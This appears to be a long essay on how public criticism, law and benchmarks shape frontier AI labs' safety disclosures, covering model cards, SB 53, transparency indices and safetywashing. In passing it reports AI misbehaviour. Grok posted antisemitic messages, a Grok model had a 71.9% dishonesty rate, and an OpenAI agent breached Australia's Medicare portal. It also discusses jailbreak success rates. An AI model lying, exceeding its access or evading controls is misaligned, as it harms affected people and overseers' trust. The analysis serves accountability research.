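Simon Willison, the programmer who documented the Llama 4 dispute on his blog, published *Grok 4* (Willison, 2025) the day after the model's release. He pointed out that Grok 4 had no model card, but his main complaint was that an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages that week and called itself "MechaHitler". He warned that such mistakes "do not build developer trust!" and that xAI had to do better if it expected people to build on Grok.

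This is the clearest complaint from a downstream developer in these cases. But Willison also tested the model, called its price competitive and added it to his price list. He did not urge readers to avoid it.

Employees of rival laboratories criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek all publish model cards. DeepLearning.AI, whose newsletter many programmers read, mentioned the missing report more neutrally in *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

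Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results. His reply defended xAI against the charge of carelessness, but it also showed that the company was keeping its results private.

xAI dealt with the antisemitic posts much faster than with the missing card. By July 12 it had published an explanation of what went wrong, and it posted changes to Grok 4's instructions on GitHub when that model also misbehaved. The card took about six weeks. Millions of people could see the offensive posts, while only people who follow AI releases closely would miss a model card.

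The card came out in August with a risk management framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes the card as the company's first, so xAI changed its practice after the criticism. Other causes are possible, since xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, and California's legislature was considering SB 53. Even so, this is the strongest case of public criticism leading a frontier lab to publish a kind of report it had not published before.

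Outsiders soon used the new documents to criticize xAI. In its framework, the company said it would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A coda to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, with a model card that gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model mainly for programming. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* brought the story to a wider audience.

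Publishing the 71.9% figure was real disclosure because the result was bad and outsiders could compare it with xAI's own limit. It does not seem to have hurt xAI much. The company kept publishing cards, including the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* in November 2025 and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* in April 2026.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and a mistaken complaint

In March 2026, Parv Mahajan and a colleague published a post on the forum LessWrong titled *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art). OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-5.4 on March 5, Thinking and Pro, but the system card covered only Thinking. Pro costs much more and takes longer to answer. OpenAI had published some of Pro's scores on ability benchmarks, including 89.3% on a test of web browsing, but no safety results.

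While testing another model, they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better. When they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare with theirs, they found none, although GPT-5.2 Pro had been on sale since December 11, 2025.

Readers then corrected them on two points, and the pair added a prominent note to the post. Pro seems to run the Thinking model several times and pick the best answer, so it is probably not a separate model. The gap also went back further than they had thought, at least to o3-pro, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz were among those who commented on it then.

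The correction weakens the complaint, but extra computation can still make a system more dangerous. If a model completes a hazardous task with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds on 20% of tries has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. That is an upper limit on the user's chance of getting the right answer, because the system must also recognize it. Whether Pro needs its own tests therefore depends on how OpenAI tested Thinking. If the testers kept the best of many attempts, they would already have measured much of what Pro adds, but they may have missed it if they allowed only one.

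One commenter believed that OpenAI considers the extra layer safe whenever the underlying model is safe. For GPT-5, however, OpenAI tested the Pro version on biology separately, because the Thinking version was already near OpenAI's "High" danger threshold and more computation could raise the score. According to 4o4-ai's summary of the later GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI similarly uses the base model's tests to cover most of Pro's safety and adds a few tests where needed. Mahajan and his colleague kept their recommendations because outsiders cannot check when OpenAI decides that Pro needs its own tests.

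The episode also shows how hard it is to notice an omission when a related card exists. The safety researchers had expected every leading model to have a card, yet they overlooked the gap for months. They suggested that people outside the labs form a reading club to read each system card within days of its release. They also proposed that a team of one to three people run a standard set of safety tests on every major model released without a substantial card.

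### Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and California's law

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It was the company's first model since it acquired Cursor, the coding tool company whose users had traced Composer 2 to Kimi, and Cursor's customers got access immediately. SpaceXAI did not publish a model card with the release. The programmer Addy Osmani praised the model's engineering but wanted SpaceXAI to publish its safeguards and governance, believing this would make the case for using Grok "a lot stronger".

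Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, complained more bluntly that people who build agents needed to know how the model fails. Park also explained that they might use it anyway because it was cheaper. Grok 4.5 cost $6 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. A firm that generates a billion tokens a month would pay $9,000 a month more for Terra if it refused Grok over the missing card.

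SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated July 14, followed within a week and includes results on cyberattacks, biology, self-harm and jailbreaks. The company reports that when testers used jailbreaks, the model complied with 0.73% of the prompts it should have refused. In a comparison of hacking ability, the first version scored Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 0.0% because that model had refused the tasks. On July 20, SpaceXAI replaced that score with 78.1%, Anthropic's own figure with safeguards off, beside 80.4% for Grok 4.5.

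SB 53 probably required SpaceXAI to publish a report on Grok 4.5 by launch day. The law's text in AGORA makes the report due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and a model card can serve as the report. Grok 4.5 would be exempt only if its training used no more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 had already passed that level in February 2025 and that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. SpaceXAI has not published a figure for Grok 4.5, which is the first model in a new family, but to be exempt it would have to have used at most about a fifth of Grok 4's computing. Because SpaceX is an affiliate, SpaceXAI is also very likely above the revenue threshold at which the law requires a fuller report on catastrophic risk.

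If so, the card was about six days late, unless SpaceXAI had put the required information elsewhere on its website by July 8. Critics may have shortened the delay, but it is hard to credit them with the card itself because the law already required it.

The complaint that Grok 4.6 launched without a model card seems to have been wrong. On August 13, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) called it SpaceXAI's second model in a row without a card. But Grok 4.5's card had been out for a month by then, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, the day of the launch. The card may have gone online later than its date, after Forkast checked. SpaceXAI revised it on August 17 and listed corrections to earlier results, so a first version existed by then. Grok 4.7 also has a card, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers readers to it.

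Mistakes like this weaken public criticism. A company that is blamed despite publishing on time has less reason to be prompt again, and readers who discover the error may doubt later complaints.

Since SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has moved from criticizing labs for missing safety reports to criticizing them for incomplete ones. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework called for. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the document but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

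The second complaint was about information OpenAI had said it would produce. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes risk tiers for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that none of OpenAI's major releases since then (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) had come with a tier in any category. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to tests under its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra's cyber ability "critical", the highest level. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control.

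In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it assesses before release, despite objections from some governance experts. A similar category, harmful manipulation, appeared in its 2026 framework, which OpenAI describes as aligning its practices with regulatory requirements. The law apparently led OpenAI to restore on paper a category that critics had failed to save. But OpenAI had still not published a tier for it by mid-September, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company of its size.

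### A breach that outsiders did not know about

All these critics knew what to ask for because companies announce their models, but companies don't have to announce their accidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor.

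During those months, nobody outside the company could have demanded a report on the breach. A developer using OpenAI's agents might have wanted to restrict the agents' network access, but had no reason to think anything had happened. In the earlier inequality, q, the chance that people notice an omission, was close to zero, so it made no difference how many customers would have cared.

California's reporting rule might not have helped. Most of its "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A breach with minor effects could easily fall outside all of these categories. Any report would also have gone confidentially to a Californian office, not to the Australian government.

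*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists unauthorized access to outside databases among the risks that are no longer hypothetical. It urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and predicts that other governments will want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

Customers could ask laboratories to publish incident reports on a schedule, such as every quarter, even when there is nothing to report. People would then notice a missing report just as they notice a missing model card. A laboratory could still leave out an incident, but it would have to make a false statement instead of saying nothing.

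### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Journalists usually look at one release at a time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, compares companies across 100 kinds of information about how they build, test and distribute their main models. A company gets a point for each kind it discloses in enough detail.

The standard can be strict. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* asks for the five largest sources of training data from a developer's own products. The answer on file quotes general wording about the prompts, files and images that users provide, and xAI scored 0. A company can earn another point by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Neither item is a safety disclosure, so a company could gain or lose many points without changing what it says about danger.

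The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Meta's 2024 score was for Llama 2 and its 2025 score was for Llama 4. Safety experts had already criticized Llama 4's brief model card. At first sight, publishing the rankings did little to keep companies open.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Many of the questions changed between the editions, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. The 2024 edition also covered only developers that had agreed to take part, while the 2025 edition added several that disclose little, including xAI, which scored 14. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49, so most of the fall in the headline figure comes from the different mix of companies. Meta's drop is too large to dismiss in this way, though the new questions may account for some of it.

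IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which sell mainly to businesses, had the highest scores in 2025. IBM and Writer had also improved since 2024. This fits the idea that corporate buyers reward documentation, but Amazon also sells its models to businesses and scored 39. IBM's customers include many banks and government agencies with strict purchasing rules, and these customers may have influenced its score more than ordinary programmers did.

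In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, graded nine companies on safety, based on their policies, research and disclosures. Four of them, including xAI, did not answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The next day, xAI's successor launched Grok 4.5 without a card. The grades partly depend on the views of a panel that worries a great deal about advanced AI, but the record of which companies answered the survey does not.

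### Who applied the pressure

Downstream developers played a small part in most of these disputes. The critics in the coverage of Gemini 2.5 Pro were journalists, a policy expert, lawmakers and activists. Fortune got Google's first statement by asking for one, which few programmers could have done. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI led much of the criticism of Grok 4. They know what tests a lab should have run, but they work for its competitors. The Midas Project, which brought the complaints under SB 53, is a watchdog group.

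Developers were more visible in the disputes over Grok. Willison complained within a day of Grok 4's release, a week before Fortune's article, and Osmani brought up Grok 4.5's safeguards before its card appeared. Mahajan and his colleague are harder to classify. They were paying customers who found the gap by using the product, but they were using it for safety research and cared about the gap because of biological and cyber risks.

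The public record probably understates what developers do. When a company asks its account manager for a missing model card, the request isn't public, and reporters are more likely to quote a lawmaker than a programmer. However, no company in these cases is reported to have switched models because a card was missing. Developers complained but kept using the models, which does a laboratory little harm unless the complaints spread.

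One reader of the GPT-5.4 Pro post recommended legislation instead. He had met once with his state representative in Arizona to ask for a bill modeled on the original text of New York's RAISE Act, and she introduced one. He called legislation "almost certainly the only way" to get safety tests published. That is too strong, since Grok 4's card appeared before any American law required it. But a law would apply to every company it covered, while a successful complaint usually gets one card published.

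### What earlier promises added

Labs' promises to governments made the criticism easier to write and harder to dismiss. Because of them, Fortune could report that Google had apparently broken its word to the White House and two international gatherings, not just that it was late. The British lawmakers based their letter on the Seoul commitments. xAI had not joined the White House agreement, but it had signed the Seoul one, and Nolan cited that in the article on Grok 4.

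The outcomes fit this explanation. Google and xAI eventually published cards for models that their promises seemed to cover. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, which was arguably outside its promise to the White House because that promise applied to models beyond the state of the art. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI may have considered GPT-4.1 less important than Google and xAI considered their models.

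The promises were also vague. They set no deadline, so Google could publish three weeks after release and say it had kept its word, and they did not specify whether a preview counts as a release. SB 53 sets a deadline and counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might call a preview an evaluation, but that would be hard to argue for a preview offered to college students across the country.

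The governments that received the promises also did little to enforce them. By the time Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, the Biden administration had left office, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "pro-growth AI policies" should come first. The British complaint came from individual lawmakers, not from the government that had co-hosted the Seoul summit. Critics could embarrass a company for breaking its promise, but no official would back them by insisting on the report. They have less basis for such criticism under the White House Accord of September 2026, because the companies that signed it did not promise to publish anything.

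## Disclosure that looks good and says little

A lab can answer complaints about a missing safety report with *hollow disclosure*, a document that meets the expected form but gives readers little they could use to judge or check a risk. Every statement in it may be true, and the people who wrote it may have meant well.

Community expectations can produce hollow disclosure because readers can check in seconds whether a document exists, but may need days to assess what it shows. To judge a model card's section on risks, a reader has to know which tests would have been relevant, whether they were hard enough and what a bad result would have looked like. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, met the demand for a card but included no red-teaming results.

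### The price of a thin report

The company in the earlier example has $50 million in revenue. If customers who bring in 5% of that revenue would leave over a missing report, publishing nothing costs the company an expected $2 million. A full report costs $1.3 million, so the company publishes one.

Suppose the company can also publish a thin report, which costs $50,000 to write and reveals nothing harmful. It satisfies 80% of the customers who would have left over silence. Losing the other 20% would cost the company an expected $400,000. The total of $450,000 makes the thin report by far the cheapest choice.

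Let f be the share of these customers who would recognize a thin report and leave over it, and let t be the cost of writing it. With the other symbols from the original inequality, the company prefers the full report to the thin one only if

t + f × q × s × R > c + d

In millions of dollars, this is 0.05 + 2f > 1.3, so more than 62.5% of these customers would need to be able to tell the two reports apart. That share depends on the revenue at stake.

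| Revenue that would leave over silence | Cost of silence | Cost of a full report | Cost of a thin report if 20% see through it | Share who must see through it for the full report to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.8 million | $1.3 million | $0.21 million | Impossible |
| 5% | $2 million | $1.3 million | $0.45 million | 62.5% |
| 10% | $4 million | $1.3 million | $0.85 million | 31.25% |

At 2%, the company would have published nothing if its only other option were a full report. The thin report gives it an easy way to publish something, and anyone counting reports would record a success for community pressure.

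Bad results give a company even more reason to publish a thin report. If publishing them would do $5 million of harm, the full report costs $5.3 million. Even if customers who bring in 15% of revenue would leave over silence, 87.5% of them would have to recognize how little the thin report discloses before the company would prefer the full one.

### Privacy seals on websites

Researchers have measured the results of two older voluntary schemes, a privacy seal for websites and a safety program for chemical companies. Both concern conduct more than disclosure, but in both the public could see who had joined much more easily than what members did.

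TRUSTe let companies display its privacy seal for an annual fee. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy, and later it relied mostly on companies' assessments of their own practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. The study compared about half a million popular sites using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited websites, entered a new email address in each sign-up form, and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

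| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

A seal is good news about a site only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For a seal to signal trustworthiness, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site less after seeing it. The gap was smaller but remained when Edelman compared only sites that offer sign-up forms or downloads. Such sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, which might explain part of the gap.

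The seal also seems to have lost value over time. None of the 28 sites that had it in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.41% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behavior, so the trend is approximate. The proposed explanation is that reputable companies joined first, the public was slow to update its opinion of the seal, and less reputable companies then joined to benefit from the seal's reputation. TRUSTe had little financial reason to stop them, since it earned a fee from each site it accepted. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

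TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This suggests that the process was more than a formality, but it doesn't show that the accepted sites were safer than others. TRUSTe could also have objected that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. A site could send users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal, which few visitors would have known. Edelman disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

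BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members did better. That result is weak because it rests on only three untrustworthy sites, and the estimate reversed among sites with forms or downloads. Closer checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it then closed the program to new applicants.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

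American chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1989, when public trust in the industry was falling. The worst of several accidents, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. The industry's trade association required members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

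King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. Then they calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and type of production

Firms in the program had higher relative emissions than firms outside it. They were also larger and better known, so the program attracted companies that wanted to protect a reputation and companies that wanted to hide high emissions, and some probably wanted to do both. From 1990 on, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

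The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, partly because that method can estimate the program's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half. The safest conclusion is that the program did not make members improve faster than other firms.

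King and Lenox argue that a program with a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike. Without the standard, companies respond to criticism in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. A standard model card could hide such differences between AI developers if they all put similar text under the same headings.

Outsiders could discover this only because federal rules required both members and non-members to report their emissions. There is no comparable public record of how often AI models cause harm, so a researcher can't easily check whether developers with good-looking model cards have safer models.

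### Warnings without findings

Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2% of the limitations sections in cards for the 100 most-downloaded models with cards, compared with 11.6% of those sections across all cards. Typical disclaimers warned that a model was not meant for production or for clinical diagnosis. Most of the top 100 cards had no limitations section in 2022, so the 89.2% represents only about 35 cards.

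A disclaimer can be informative. A clinic that reads "not a diagnostic tool" learns that the developer doesn't endorse that use. But it doesn't learn how often the model misses a disease, because the disclaimer would be equally true whether the model was wrong 5% or 50% of the time. Liang and colleagues counted all limitations sections that contained a disclaimer, whether or not they contained anything else. About 30% of all limitations sections discussed weaknesses in the data and 27% discussed weaknesses in the model, and the shares were similar for the top 100.

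Disclaimers may be more common on popular cards because large organizations have lawyers. A disclaimer protects the developer whether or not anyone has tested the model, so it is an easy way to fill a section that users expect to see.

Chae and colleagues report the same habit in cards from January 2026, where safety sections frequently warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the test, the failures or the kind of attack that caused them. They did not count the cases, so "frequently" is an informed impression. A downstream developer can't do much with such a warning, since it applies to every language model.

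### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

Safety benchmark scores can also be uninformative. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first gave 26 chat models a general ability score, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. If B is the table of standardized results, with one row per model, then

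ability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

PC₁ is the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, and it captured 70.8% of the variation. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

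| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text settles the question | 76.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
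| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose with models' general ability. A company that trains a larger model can therefore expect a better TruthfulQA score without doing any safety work, and it can leave the model's worse score on dangerous biology out of the announcement. BBQ includes clear questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has reported scores on the clear ones as a safety measure.

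The choice of scoring formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A developer that reports only the Brier score can therefore make a more accurate model look better calibrated.

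A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A company that needs a model to answer medical questions benefits from fewer misconceptions, whatever reduced them. The score misleads when the developer presents it as evidence of special care or of a safer model overall. Ren and colleagues also believe that companies do more safetywashing when public pressure is strong. They don't measure this, but a company choosing a thin report would respond to pressure in the same way.

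Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, followed up with four safety benchmarks for agents and up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines *precision* (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with *recall* (the share of unsafe records the model catches). If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

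F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690 without reading any of the records. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Models also ranked differently on different agent benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of 18 on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm's score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and does not separate refusing from failing, so a weak model may look safe because it can't do the task. A developer that can choose its benchmark after seeing the results could often find one that makes its model look safe.

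Wang and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution about any single correlation. One R-Judge measure had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across their first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are a small sample too, and newer models may behave differently.

Even a good refusal rate leaves out how often people make the request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, of which 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates and only 34% stated which risks they left out. They propose the calculation

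estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% and sexual requests 5.93%. Yu and colleagues' formula multiplies these shares by the fraction of requests not refused, which gives about 11 unrefused requests per million conversations for self-harm and 9,000 for sexual content. (Their table lists about 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The estimate ignores severity, and one answer that encourages self-harm may be far worse than many sexual ones.

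### Long reports with a missing step

Frontier labs' system cards usually contain far more than a disclaimer and a benchmark score, but they differ greatly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what seven companies had published about their models' dangerous abilities. Four of these models show the range.

| Model | Pages on dangerous abilities | Results for biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
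| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 36 | More than ten evaluations, with human and AI baselines |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 | Several evaluations, with human and AI baselines |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | Mentions tests by experts, but gives no numbers |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | None |

On a checklist of topics, Meta would get credit for biology and DeepSeek would not, although neither company gave readers a test result. (DeepSeek added safety results two months later, for *Nature*.) Meta also wrote that it had evaluated whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks, but did not say whether the model could.

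A long report can still fail to explain how its results support its conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results meant that a model was safe, even though many of the results looked strong enough to suggest the opposite.

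*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* uses OpenAI's o3 as its example. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but had not reached that point. Of the four biology tests it reported, o3 did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI didn't explain what result would have changed its conclusion, so readers could not tell why these scores supported it.

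This is a much smaller failing than Meta's. Stein-Perlman could dispute OpenAI's conclusion only because the company had published the scores, which a hospital or security firm could also use to draw its own conclusions. Page counts are still a poor guide to how much a report discloses, since it can be detailed about everything except its most important judgment.

The claims have since changed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a later post by Stein-Perlman, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accept that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They base their case for safety on filters that block dangerous answers and on security that stops people from stealing the weights. Readers now need evidence about those protections, which a test of the model alone can't supply. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore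 recommends reporting results both before and after safeguards. A good result with the safeguards on might only mean that the model was never capable of the task, in which case the safeguards might fail on a stronger model.

Few customers have time to examine these arguments, but specialists can do it for them, as the Norwegian research institute Simula did in 2026. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on how far readers can verify them. Reviews like this could increase f, the share of customers who recognize a thin report. Automated completeness scores may not have this effect. Reuel and colleagues, whose Evaluation Cards website counts missing details, warn that developers could present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous test.

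### Rewriting a vague statement

Here is an invented safety statement of a familiar kind:

> We rigorously tested our model against misuse, and it showed strong resistance to jailbreaks. Like all AI systems, it may occasionally produce harmful content.

An informative version might read:

> We tested version 2.1, the version now on sale, on 400 requests for help with fraud and cyberattacks. We combined each request with 10 public jailbreaks, for 4,000 attempts. With its filters on, the model gave usable help in 120 attempts (3%), compared with 280 (7%) for version 2.0. With the filters off, version 2.1 helped in 880 (22%). At least one jailbreak worked for 60 of the 400 requests (15%). Our own staff graded the answers. We tested only single messages in English. We had decided to delay the release if more than 20% of requests succeeded, and since 15% did, we went ahead. We turned off bulk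 email for new accounts because most failures involved fraud.

Each detail lets the reader do something that the vague version doesn't.

| Detail | How a reader can use it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Check that the result applies to the product they are buying |
| Test | Judge whether it resembles the misuse they worry about |
| Sample size | Estimate how much of the result could be chance |
| Result | Compare the failure rate with what they can accept |
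| Baseline | See whether the new version and its filters made a difference |
| Known gaps | Test other languages and longer conversations themselves |
| Decision | Dispute the 20% limit, or check whether the company kept to it |

The statement reports both that a single jailbreak attempt works 3% of the time and that someone willing to try all ten jailbreaks gets help with 15% of requests. A company that wanted to look good would publish only the 3%. Sample size matters too, because 3 successes in 20 requests would also give a rate of 15%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

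Readers should also know who ran the test. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Disclosing that a developer's own staff graded the answers won't reassure customers much, but it helps them decide how much weight to give the result.

For a company that really ran the tests, the main extra risk of publishing the informative version is embarrassment, because a rival's sales team can use the 15% figure against it but not the phrase "strong resistance".

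### Thin reports as a first step

Defenders of thin reports can argue that they are a first step toward better ones. Once a company has published a card, it has staff who know how to write one, and readers can ask why the next is no better. xAI went from no card to cards with unflattering numbers within weeks. King and Lenox already saw Responsible Care moving toward outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited their research with a direct role in improving the program.

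Thin disclosure doesn't reliably become more thorough. The sites with TRUSTe's seal became less trustworthy over eight years, and Meta's reporting on bias shrank from one generation of Llama to the next. Responsible Care began to change only after years of disappointing results. King believes that voluntary programs need impartial checks and some outside threat, such as regulation or advocacy campaigns, to be effective. A thin report is more likely to lead to better ones if someone measures them.

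Pressure for better reports can also backfire. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report how closely their models follow their *model specs*, or public descriptions of intended behavior. Chan warns that such a norm could lead companies to make their specs vaguer or drop the promises they find hardest to keep. Critics could show that xAI had broken its own limit on dishonesty because the limit was a number, so another company might decide it is safer not to publish one.

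Critics can reduce this danger by judging silence more harshly than a weak report. If a company with a poor card gets worse coverage than a rival with none, the easiest response is to stop publishing cards. A fair complaint about a weak card would also mention competitors that have disclosed even less.

### Details withheld for security

Some omissions protect the public. Publishing a full set of questions about biological weapons, for example, could help someone build one. Chan adds that a list of the signals a company monitors could help attackers avoid detection, and that training methods are valuable trade secrets.

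These reasons justify withholding only some details. In the invented statement, the version number, sample size and baseline would be of almost no use to an attacker, and a developer could publish everything except the 400 requests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants. To check it, someone would need the jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, the grading instructions and the exact model version. Typically the jailbreaks are under embargo and the grading instructions are missing. The embargo may be justified, but grading instructions can usually be published with the dangerous examples removed.

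*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a reporting standard even for biology and chemistry, where secrecy is easiest to defend. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with that standard and urged developers to be more open where their reporting was still limited.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. The company can help by listing what it left out and why, and by letting an independent evaluator read the full version and publish an opinion on whether the summary is fair. Chan suggests that government clients could receive documents with fewer redactions. But small firms would still have only the public version.
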